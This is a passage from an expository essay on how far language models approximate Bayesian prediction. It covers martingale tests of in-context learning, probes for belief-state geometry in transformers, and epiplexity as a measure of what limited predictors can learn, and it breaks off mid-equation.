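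This is the martingale property. A flip that the predictor invented can't provide information about the real coin, so on average it shouldn't change the prediction. Suppose instead that the prediction rose from 0.6 to 0.8 after an invented head and fell to 0.5 after an invented tail. The average would be 0.68, so the predicted chance of heads would have risen without any new evidence. Every Bayesian predictor that treats the order of flips as irrelevant has this property, whatever its prior. Some useless predictors have it too, such as one that always assigns heads a probability of 0.5.

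Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave the models coin flips, numbers from a Gaussian distribution, or invented patient records, and had them generate continuations. They then checked whether the continuations drifted more than a reference Bayesian model's would.

- **Coin flips:** After 50 flips, most models passed on continuations of 25 flips, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. On continuations of 100 flips, failures were more common.
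- **Gaussian numbers:** In the main test, every model they ran except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian model in other versions.
- **Patient records:** GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed.

As the number of observed flips grew, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain of the coin's bias more slowly than a Bayesian model would, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in these models is Bayesian.

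Falck and colleagues allowed for small errors by relying mainly on short continuations and removing outliers, because a model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also been instruction-tuned, which makes their failures poor evidence about pre-training. Falck and colleagues suggest that this tuning may explain why the two models did worse than GPT-3 on coins.

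A bigger limitation is that the best predictor of text might also fail the test. The property holds only if order is irrelevant, which is rarely true of text. In the ice-cream diary, after a first entry of 3, the best predictor gives a probability of about 0.278 to another 3 the next day, but only 0.268 the day after, because the first entry is weaker evidence about the weather on later days. It therefore fails the martingale test while doing exact Bayesian inference. A language model given a string of digits may reasonably allow for trends, habits or a human author trying to make the digits look random. Falck and colleagues' results show that the models didn't treat the data as independent draws from one fixed distribution, but not that they departed from the Bayesian answer for their own training text, which nobody can calculate.

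### Bayesian on average over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail exact tests of this kind and ask how many bits the failures add to prediction loss. A model may change its predictions when someone reorders the examples and still predict nearly as well as an exact Bayesian predictor.

They split the cost, measured against the Bayesian answer, into two parts:

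average excess loss over orderings = excess loss of the averaged prediction + cost of using a single ordering

Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, but a model gives 0.7 for one ordering of the flips and 0.5 for another. Its predictions average 0.6, so the first part is zero. But each prediction is off by 0.1, so using one ordering at a time adds about 0.031 bits of loss on average.

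Chlon and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and mixed a 1% uniform distribution into their predictions to avoid very low probabilities. With 256 coin flips in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions were 0.020 bits from the Bayesian answer, and the 14-billion-parameter model's were 0.011 bits from it. With four symbols instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

These gaps are small in absolute terms, but little is left to learn after 256 flips. An exact Bayesian predictor's excess loss at that point, averaged over coins, is about 0.003 bits. The smaller model's gap adds 0.020 bits, which brings its excess loss to roughly that of an exact predictor that has seen only about 30 flips. By this measure, the smaller model fails to use most of the evidence in its prompt.

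After so many flips, almost any method that counts heads also gives nearly the Bayesian answer. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a predictor that uses the frequencies seen so far as its probabilities. The models were closer than this predictor to the Bayesian answer, especially with few examples, when the predictor gives zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet appeared. This rules out raw frequency counting, the crudest alternative, but smoothed counting rules other than the Bayesian one would also reserve some probability for unseen symbols.

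Networks trained specifically for Bayesian prediction can do much better. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer that takes its prior from example datasets at the start of the prompt. It matched exact Bayesian predictors for several families of priors, and reordering the examples could have very little effect, even though nothing in the architecture guarantees this. On their swap task, Dalal and colleagues found that the entropy of GPT-4o's predictions was off by 0.60 bits, compared with 0.011 for their purpose-trained transformer. The size of this gap is only approximate, because they had to estimate the commercial models' probabilities from incomplete data and those models had never trained on the task.

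### From outputs to computation

Most of these experiments are evidence about a network's outputs, not about how it computes them. In the secret-code task, for instance, an exact Bayesian calculation eliminates codes from a set of 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but crossing off the outputs already used gives the same probabilities, so a network using either method is equally Bayesian in its predictions. Feder and Urbanke's forecasts also concern outputs, though they rule out more alternatives because they include the network's mistakes.

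Agarwal and colleagues looked inside their transformers and found that removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. One attention head in the first layer was especially important. In the later layers, attention outputs lay along a curve ordered by the entropy of the correct prediction. This suggests that the network represents how uncertain its prediction should be and builds up its answer over several layers. But a layer can be necessary without performing a step of Bayes' rule, and a network that only counted the remaining outputs would also need to represent entropy.

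*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained networks can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but points out that this doesn't show that gradient training is itself Bayesian updating over the weights. Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that it is. Wurgaft and colleagues do model training as Bayesian, but their evidence is that the formula predicts the networks' outputs, and those outputs would be the same if gradient descent favoured simple predictors for some other reason.

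We can learn more about what a network computes when it fails a test than when it passes. A network that computed the exact posterior for a coin would have passed Falck and colleagues' test, so a clear failure rules out that computation on that prompt, whereas a pass would have been consistent with many computations. Likewise, the networks that never recognised rotations can't have been weighing rotations correctly against arbitrary codes.

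## Tracking the hidden state of a process

A predictor that has every rule of a process must still infer the current state, as with the weather in the ice-cream diary. The Zero-One-Random process, an example from Shai and colleagues, repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1, and a random bit. Half of its tokens are 0s, so a predictor without the current position in the cycle can only give 0 and 1 equal probability, at a loss of 1 bit per token. Once it has inferred the position, it loses 1 bit only on the random token, an average of a third of a bit per token.

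### Updating a belief

A belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states of a process, given the tokens seen so far. For a hidden Markov model, Bayes' rule turns into matrix multiplication. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the belief is a row of probabilities b, then after token x it becomes

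b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of b T⁽ˣ⁾)

The sum is the probability the predictor gave to x before seeing it. Dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Call the three states of the example Zero, One and Random, after the token each one emits next. In that order, with semicolons between rows, the matrices are

T⁽⁰⁾ = [0 1 0; 0 0 0; ½ 0 0] and T⁽¹⁾ = [0 0 0; 0 0 1; ½ 0 0]

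Before any tokens, the belief is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Suppose the first token is a 1. Multiplying by T⁽¹⁾ gives (⅙, 0, ⅓), which sums to ½, so the new belief is (⅓, 0, ⅔). The 1 probably came from the One state, in which case a random bit is next, but it may have been the random bit itself. If a 0 follows, multiplying by T⁽⁰⁾ gives (⅓, ⅓, 0), and dividing by the sum, ⅔, gives (½, ½, 0). After another 0, the state is known with certainty, because the One state can't emit a 0.

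| Tokens so far | Zero | One | Random | Probability that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 10 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three different beliefs in the table (after no tokens, after 10 and after 01) give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For example, if the next token is a 0, the token after it must be a 1 in the case of 10 and a 0 in the case of 01. A predictor that kept only its next-token probabilities could not tell these two cases apart, so it could not predict that later token correctly in both.

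This analysis of prediction comes from computational mechanics, which physicists first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. One of its results is that predicting a process usually requires keeping track of more states than generating it. For example, the Zero-One-Random process has three states, but an observer who starts with no information can pass through seven different beliefs about which state it is in.

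### The residual stream and linear probes

To find out whether a network carries beliefs like these, researchers have to look at its activations. At each token position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and other layers process the list within each position. Every layer adds its results to the list, so it serves as the network's working memory. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the list into a score for each possible next token, and the network converts the scores into probabilities.

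A linear probe tests whether some quantity can be read from the stream by simple weighted sums. If a holds the activations and b the correct belief, the researcher looks for a matrix W and a vector c that make

b ≈ W a + c

with the smallest squared error over many inputs. A common measure of success is R², the share of the variation in b that the probe accounts for. The probe is a separate tool and plays no part in the network's own predictions.

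### A fractal in 64 dimensions

Shai and colleagues tried this on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, each with probability 0.05. Then, with probability 0.85, it emits the letter that goes with its new state.

A belief about which of three states a process is in can be represented as a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. Each letter moves the point, and the update for any one letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle inside it. Applying the three updates repeatedly, in every possible order, produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The fractal is a good test because such an intricate shape is unlikely to appear in a network by accident.

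They trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the letters from at most 10 tokens of context. Using a probe, they found a two-dimensional plane in the final residual stream where the activations formed the predicted fractal, with each input's activation close to its correct position.

Shai and colleagues checked whether the probe could have produced the fractal by itself. They fitted it to 20% of the inputs and found a similar error on the other 80%. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but removed its connection to the text. The probe then put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the loss fell.

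Mess3 is a weak test of whether a network keeps information that it doesn't need for the next token. The probability that the next letter is A is about 0.114 + 0.659 × (the probability of the state that goes with A), so the next-letter probabilities form a smaller copy of the same fractal. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must compute those probabilities for its output anyway. The result does show that they appear in the stream in a simple linear form.

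The Random-Random-XOR process tests this directly. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about its five states, and many of them imply the same next-token probabilities. For example, whatever the first random bit is, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the first bit still helps determine the third.

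Shai and colleagues compared the distances between pairs of points in the probe's projection with the distances between the corresponding beliefs and found an R² of 0.95. For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. Fitting the probe to beliefs gave beliefs an advantage in this comparison, but no linear probe could have separated the beliefs if the activations had contained only next-token probabilities.

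However, the probe found the beliefs only when it could read all the layers together, not in the final layer or any other single layer. That makes sense for layers near the output, where the network can discard any distinction that doesn't affect the next token.

### How attention approximates the update

The exact update works through the tokens in order, and each step needs the result of the one before. Attention instead processes all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gets round this. Its attention layer computes something close to

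long-run frequencies + Σ (belief given one earlier token alone − long-run frequencies)

where the sum runs over the tokens so far. Each token adds its own correction, regardless of the others, and the correction fades with distance. In the version of Mess3 that they analysed most closely, it shrinks by a factor of 0.55 with each step back.

The sum is close to the exact answer. After three As in a row, it gives the matching state a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the exact update. Plotted for all inputs, the sums also form a fractal, but its shape is visibly different, and the layer after attention transforms it into the correct one. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the attention pattern and the intermediate fractal from the theory and found both in the trained network. They located the fractals with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations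 vary most and doesn't use the correct beliefs. These findings are stronger evidence than a probe alone because they cover the steps of the computation as well as the result.

### Separate parts in separate directions

A belief about a realistic process would require far more numbers than any residual stream has dimensions. For a board game, it would need a probability for every possible position. Shai and colleagues therefore concluded that a network could only store such a belief in compressed form.

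If a process consists of independent parts, a belief about its hidden state can be represented with fewer numbers. A joint belief about two three-state parts has nine probabilities, eight of which can vary freely. If the tokens never create a dependence between the parts, each joint probability is the product of two separate ones, and four free numbers are enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* tests whether networks use this smaller representation. Its training data combined five small processes, three of them versions of Mess3, into single tokens with 432 possible values. The token labels did not show that the tokens had parts. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only 10.

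In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, down from about 100 before training. The beliefs about different parts lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so the network could change one without disturbing the others. Networks with a residual stream of 480 dimensions, enough for the joint belief, also separated the parts, so a shortage of dimensions doesn't explain the separation.

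The networks kept separate beliefs about the parts even when this made their predictions worse. In another experiment, random tokens replaced some of the real ones. Because an observer can't tell which tokens are real, its beliefs about the parts become linked, and keeping them separate loses information. At every noise level, the networks were using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They later spread into more dimensions and recovered the lost information when there was a lot of noise, but stayed at about 10 when there was little.

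The next-token loss can't explain a preference for a form that predicts worse, so the preference is an inductive bias. Part of it may come from the unembedding, whose scores act as log probabilities. For independent parts, the log probability of a token is a sum with one term per part, which is easy to compute when the network represents the parts in separate directions. As with Mess3, the belief about each part also corresponds exactly to the prediction for that part's next output. These experiments therefore don't show whether networks separate information they will need only later.

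### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can recover beliefs about a hidden state even from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained 15 small transformers on processes with four hidden states, varying how clearly the tokens revealed the state. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss, and probes on them recovered the beliefs with R² of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 as the states became harder to infer. Probes on a transformer with random weights did about as well. Probes that read only the last four tokens also did about as well in the easiest setting, and did clearly better than the other probes in the two harder ones.

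The sum that Piotrowski and colleagues found suggests why. If a belief is roughly a sum of corrections from recent tokens, a probe can compute that sum itself from any activations that carry the tokens, including those of an untrained transformer. Shai and colleagues' fractal became sharper with training, so this can't fully explain their result, but a high R² means little unless it is compared with the R² for an untrained network.

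A more demanding test is to change the activations and measure the effect on the output. X grouped activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states, and copied activations from one sequence into another. Copying from a different cluster changed the prediction more than copying from the same one. The difference in KL divergence was 0.227 when the tokens revealed the state clearly, 0.072 in the middle setting and 0.002 in the hardest. The network's predictions therefore depended on the clusters, but hardly at all in the hardest setting, where the probe still had an R² of 0.78.

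A network may also have no need for a running belief. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state process. It attended to the most recent tokens, and its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight tokens. In many processes, old tokens carry little information. If a token's correction is multiplied by 0.55 at each step, it falls below 1% of its initial size after eight steps. Even in the Zero-One-Random process, any three consecutive tokens determine the position in the cycle, so a six-entry table predicts as well as the belief update once three tokens have appeared.

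### Evidence from natural-language models

Nobody has a list of the hidden states of English, so there is no correct belief to fit a probe to. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden state to otherwise ordinary text. Google's Gemma-2-2B model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. About every 20 tokens, the active direction changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter network on the documents alone.

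Jerpelea calculated the beliefs of an ideal observer that knew the ring and could run Gemma with each of the eight nudges. A probe on the new network matched these beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's top choice was the true state 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

Most of this came from recognising the style of each state. A control network trained on documents in which the state could jump to any of the other seven reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. The remaining 0.08 seems to come from learning the ring, because the gap vanished when Jerpelea tested only the text before each document's first change of state, where knowing the ring doesn't help. So a network can learn how a hidden state moves even when that state only slightly affects ordinary-looking text, but this network made little use of what it learned.

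Existing language models can also infer a hidden source from numbers in the prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. When the distribution's mean jumped from 300 to 700, the mean of the predictions followed quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

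The activations for different means lay along a curve. When Sarfati and colleagues pushed activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the prediction at 500 became far too wide, whereas pushing them along the curve kept its spread close to normal. They interpret this as evidence against treating beliefs as flat. But a model evenly split between a mean of 300 and a mean of 700 should also make a wide prediction, and the halfway point in a flat triangle of beliefs represents such a split.

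Dai and colleagues gave 12 language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. As the sequences grew longer, the language models' predictions generally approached those of a Bayesian predictor given the process. No single known algorithm matched the language models' predictions in every setting. Changing the activations along a few directions changed the predictions, but some information that probes could decode from early layers had no effect on later layers.

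In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the hidden state. Levinson (2026) instead searched the larger Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes that might represent beliefs about real text, in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, most of them inactive at any moment, and found 13 candidate groups of features. If a shape represents a belief, a point's position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two samples, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

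One of the five, which seemed to concern grammatical person (I, you, or he and she), also scored highest when Levinson tried to steer the model's writing with it. Its score was 0.42, but a random group reached 0.36, and the corner for "you" was hard to identify even in unsteered text. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. They are weak evidence of beliefs about the hidden states of real text, though the most direct so far.

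### Does the loss require a summary?

To predict as well as possible, a recurrent network has to keep a belief state in some form, because it can't access earlier tokens again and loses any information it doesn't keep in memory. A transformer can still access earlier tokens through attention.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer can predict the next token optimally without its final layer holding a belief state, because attention gives it access to earlier tokens. The paper defines a belief state broadly, as any vector from which one could generate the rest of the text with the right probabilities. Suppose that the only two texts are ACA and BCB, equally likely. The second letter is always C, so the final layer can hold exactly the same vector after A as after B. That vector is not a belief state, because it doesn't determine whether the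 text ends in A or B. The model can still predict the last letter by using attention to copy the first, so its loss is as low as possible, at one bit for the whole text.

Training a network to predict several future tokens separately doesn't close the gap. If the texts are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, each of the last two letters is equally likely to be A or B whether the first letter is D or S. A network can therefore discard the first letter and still give the right probabilities for each of the other two, but it would lose the fact that they match after D and differ after S.

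Shai and colleagues suggest a weaker requirement, that the belief must be represented somewhere in the layers at each position, though not necessarily in the last layer. The loss doesn't require this either. In longer texts such as ACCA and BCCB, the network doesn't have to record the opening letter at the first C, because it can look it up from the second C. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The representations their trained networks learned are therefore a result of gradient descent on these processes, since reaching the optimum of the loss didn't require them.

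If the loss doesn't require a summary, developers can add a term that does. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, train a transformer together with a small second network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next token. In the ACA example, the vectors after AC and BC must differ because they lead to different letters. The second network receives the same C in both cases, so it can predict the difference only if the vectors after A and B already differ. Teoh and colleagues prove that when both kinds of prediction are perfect, every vector is a belief state. One can then compute the next token's probabilities from the vector, update the vector with that token, and continue to the end of the text without rereading earlier tokens.

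Predicting the next token and predicting the next vector are both necessary. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, points out that a network whose vector never changes can predict its next vector perfectly while learning nothing from the text. On the Zero-One-Random process, its loss would be the full 1 bit per token. A network can also predict every token perfectly while part of its vector drifts at random in a direction that the unembedding ignores. Running the vector forward without new text would then produce an error that grows with every step.

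Hong also states that minimizing the ordinary loss requires only that the vector determine the next token's probabilities. If the vector merges texts with different next-token probabilities, the excess loss is the average KL divergence from the right prediction for each text to the blended one. Merging adds no loss when the probabilities agree, as they do after 10 and 01. A low next-token loss doesn't guarantee that the vector can predict the whole future, which is a stronger condition.

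Adding the extra term made the networks' summaries more compact. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Ordinary training and the new method both produced legal next turns 100% of the time on familiar kinds of route, but the summary vectors spread over about 160 dimensions with ordinary training and 53 with the new method. When random detours interrupted a route, 85% of routes were valid with ordinary training and 95% with the new method. A network trained to predict several tokens ahead, a method without such a theorem, did almost as well, with about 58 dimensions and the same 95%.

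The effect on ordinary language was much smaller. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best version raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, but its next-token loss was about 0.03 nats per token higher than with ordinary training. Either ordinary training already produces most of the summary that these benchmarks require, or the benchmarks rarely require one.

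## What a predictor with limited computation has to learn

Updating a belief about three hidden states takes a few multiplications, but for many texts, inferring what produced the words takes far more computation than producing them did. The Bayesian argument assumes an ideal predictor that can do all of this computation. A real network can do only a limited amount per token, so it may need methods that the generative process doesn't use.

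### Harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a model trained on human text can only become as capable as the people who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. As in Cao and Vempala's factoring prompt, the predictor gets the product first. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes with 100 digits, so if the factors are that long, a predictor that can't factor the product loses about 324 bits on the first factor. A predictor that can factor it loses 1 bit, because it can't tell from the product which factor is listed first.

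Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to produce. A scientist learns an experiment's results by running it, but a predictor has to assign them probabilities beforehand. A rapper can spend an hour on a verse that a model must predict with one forward pass per token. People can make mistakes without knowing which ones they tend to make, but a predictor needs to know this. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than writing a realistic one.

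*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar example from a 2019 talk by Ilya Sutskever. He argued that a model able to predict the culprit's name when a murder mystery reveals it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. The mystery's author may never have worked this out, because an author can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues.

The reward for solving the case is small, however. With five equally likely suspects, a predictor that cannot identify the culprit loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, on the name, in a book of perhaps 100,000 tokens. It could recover part of that loss by using genre conventions, such as making the culprit the least obvious suspect.

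Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that we can infer little about a real system from the difficulty of an unbounded task. One argued that brains are predictors too, and that predicting the next signals from the retina is as hard, in the limit, as predicting the internet. Brains and language models therefore have to be compared by how well they actually predict, which depends on each system's architecture and limits. Another saw no reason to expect existing architectures, at any realistic size, to come close to perfect prediction.

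Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting a specific argument, that training on human text must stop improving a model once it reaches human ability. The first critic accepted this narrower point, which follows from the loss. The excess loss stays above zero until the model matches the source's distribution, whether or not the model has reached human ability. This shows only what the objective rewards, and how far a network can improve depends on its computation and on what gradient descent can find.

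### People against small models

People are worse at next-token prediction than even small language models. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess the next token of web pages and showed them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant. Practice barely helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

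Part of the gap may come from the format, since people aren't used to dividing text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. That filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.

The loss depends on the whole distribution, not just the top guess, but nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. So in a second game, players saw a passage and two candidates, the real next token and one generated by GPT-2 small, and stated how likely one of them was to be real. Such comparisons are enough to calculate a probability. If a player considers one rival half as likely as the right token, another a quarter as likely and all others impossible, the player's probability for the right token is 1 / (1 + ½ + ¼), or 0.57. People also did worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, on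 this measure. The estimate is rough because some players found the scoring confusing and people are bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

Yet people write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor needs the probabilities of all the plausible ones, even when they differ only in details that don't affect coherence. This difference supports Yudkowsky's view that predicting text is harder than writing it, and shows that a model can predict better than people without reasoning better.

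People read predictable words faster, so psychologists use models' word probabilities to explain how long readers spend on each word. In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also explained reading times better. From about 2022 the relationship reversed, as newer models began to assign high probabilities to words that human readers do not find predictable. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute this widening gap between models and readers mainly to memory.

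An English-speaking child has typically met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has stored Elvis Presley's birthplace can predict "Tupelo" where many readers can't. It can also retrieve a word that appeared thousands of words earlier, which readers have usually forgotten. The evidence that stored facts cause the mismatch is still indirect. Models, especially large ones, predict proper names much better than readers do, and models trained on less text fit reading times better. If Oh and Linzen are right, much of the advantage over human readers comes from knowledge and recall, and involves little of the detective work in Sutskever's example.

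### Structure and noise for a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues wanted to measure how much a predictor with a fixed computing budget can learn from a dataset. They started from the two-part code and allowed only programs that finish within a time limit T. The best such program is

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ (1 / P(X))] within time T

where X is the dataset, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is an average over datasets from the source. The two parts of this shortest total are the epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H:

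S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ (1 / P*(X))]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a model can usefully hold under that time limit. Time-bounded entropy is the part of the data that remains unpredictable. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no model improves on a very short program that gives heads and tails equal probability. A string that repeats 01 has little of either.

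The time limit matters most when a short program produces output that looks random. Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. The output's ordinary entropy is 128 bits, and its Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly higher, because the generator and the seed together form a short program. With unlimited time, a predictor could try every seed, but Finzi and colleagues prove that for any efficient predictor, the time-bounded entropy of such output is close to its full length and the epiplexity is close to a small constant.

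Proving that a source has a lot of epiplexity is harder. Assuming that one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources provably grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. This guarantee is very weak, since logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth estimated for natural data. The evidence for large amounts of epiplexity therefore comes from measurements.

### Reading structure off a loss curve

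Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues used neural networks and estimated how many bits it would take to describe a trained one. Their simpler estimate, which Blier and Ollivier obtained from prequential coding, is the total loss during training minus the finished network's loss on the same data. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over the first million tokens and then stays at 3, the area is a triangle of ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. Random data give an area of zero because the loss never falls, and very repetitive data give a small area because the loss falls almost at once.

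The estimate is not a strict bound, because it subtracts one upper limit from another and the description whose length it estimates might take too long to decode. A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on text generated by the first, the teacher. If sender and receiver both have the current student, the sender can specify each new piece of training text in about as many bits as the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions to the student's. Adding up these divergences gives the length of an actual code for the finished student. These lengths were typically several times smaller than the simpler estimates but ranked datasets in much the same way.

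For each computing budget, Finzi and colleagues tried networks of different sizes with different amounts of training and looked for the combination with the shortest total code. Their figures therefore describe what transformers learned in these runs. Another kind of program might predict the same data equally well with fewer bits.

### Three short rules

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight patterns three cells can form, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to read a starting row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, under three of these rules.

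| Rule | The new cell is 1 when | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the left cell is 0 | low | low |
| 30 | either the left cell is 1, or at least one of the centre and right cells is, but not both | high | low |
| 54 | either the centre cell is 1, or at least one of the left and right cells is, but not both | medium | high |

All three rules are very short, and swapping the left and centre cells turns rule 30 into rule 54. The starting row determines the final row, so a predictor with unlimited time would have zero loss in every case.

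Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value at every step. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so each cell has the value that started 48 places to its left. The transformers learned this quickly. On rule 30 their loss never improved, as would also happen with coin flips. On rule 54 it fell slowly throughout training, because the patterns are complicated but partly predictable. Evidently, a program's length and running time don't determine how much a limited predictor can learn from its output.

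### Inferring what the generator already had

In the murder mystery, the author has information that the reader must infer. Finzi and colleagues built two simple sources with this property.

The first source generates a row of 32 random cells and applies rule 30 to it four times. A transformer receives the starting row with h cells missing and predicts the final row one cell at a time. A transformer can compute four steps of the rule, so the difficulty comes from the missing cells. There are 2ʰ equally likely ways to fill them in, so the lowest possible loss on the whole final row is h bits. The networks reached this loss for every h tested, up to 5, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h.

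One would expect that pattern if the networks ran every candidate through the rule and eliminated those that disagreed with the cells revealed so far. Three missing cells give eight candidates. Each revealed cell that rules out half of the remaining candidates adds one bit of loss, so after three such cells only one candidate is left and the rest of the row is certain. The generator never eliminates candidates, because it starts with the complete row. Estimated epiplexity rose with the number of missing cells. Finzi and colleagues inferred the strategy from the losses and the computation but did not look for it inside the networks.

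Trying every candidate soon takes too much computation, but sometimes there is a method that takes less. The second source generates each sequence from a new Markov chain on eight symbols. The sequence begins with a table of the probabilities of what follows each symbol, with h of its eight rows missing. If a symbol's row is present, the network can look up the probabilities. Otherwise it has to estimate them from what has followed that symbol so far. Suppose all possible rows are equally likely beforehand, and the symbol has appeared ten times before and was followed by B three times. The posterior predictive probability that B comes next is then (3 + 1) / (10 + 8), or about 0.22.

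The generator has the whole table, so it never estimates anything. The networks first learned to use the visible rows and later learned to estimate the missing ones. Their final loss matched the lowest achievable by combining the two methods. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when none or all were, because only the mixed cases required both methods.

Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that there is no general limit on how much longer the best predictor can be than the program that generated the data, even if the predictor has more time to run. They also argue that the effect doesn't depend on predicting from left to right, because any model that has to assign a probability to data it is given faces the same problem. For example, training a variational autoencoder requires a separate network, the encoder, to infer hidden variables from each example. Once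 training is finished, the encoder isn't needed to generate new samples.

### One-way functions and the order of the data

By the chain rule, the entropy of a pair is the same whichever half comes first, but the loss of an efficient predictor can depend on the order. Let f be a one-way function that maps each n-bit string to a different n-bit string, let x be a uniformly random n-bit string, and let y = f(x). If the predictor starts with x, its total expected loss can be as low as n bits, because it can compute y from x. If it starts with y, it has an expected loss of at least n bits on y, which is also uniformly random, and then a further loss on x, because it cannot efficiently invert f.

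The reason is that a good predictor of x could be used to reverse f. If it gave the right x an average probability of one in a million, sampling from it would reverse f one time in a million. If f is one-way, no efficient algorithm can do even that for long enough strings. The average probability must eventually fall below 1/nᶜ for every constant c, so the expected loss on x eventually exceeds c · log₂ n bits.

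This creates a difficulty for the Bayesian argument. Bayes' rule requires

p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

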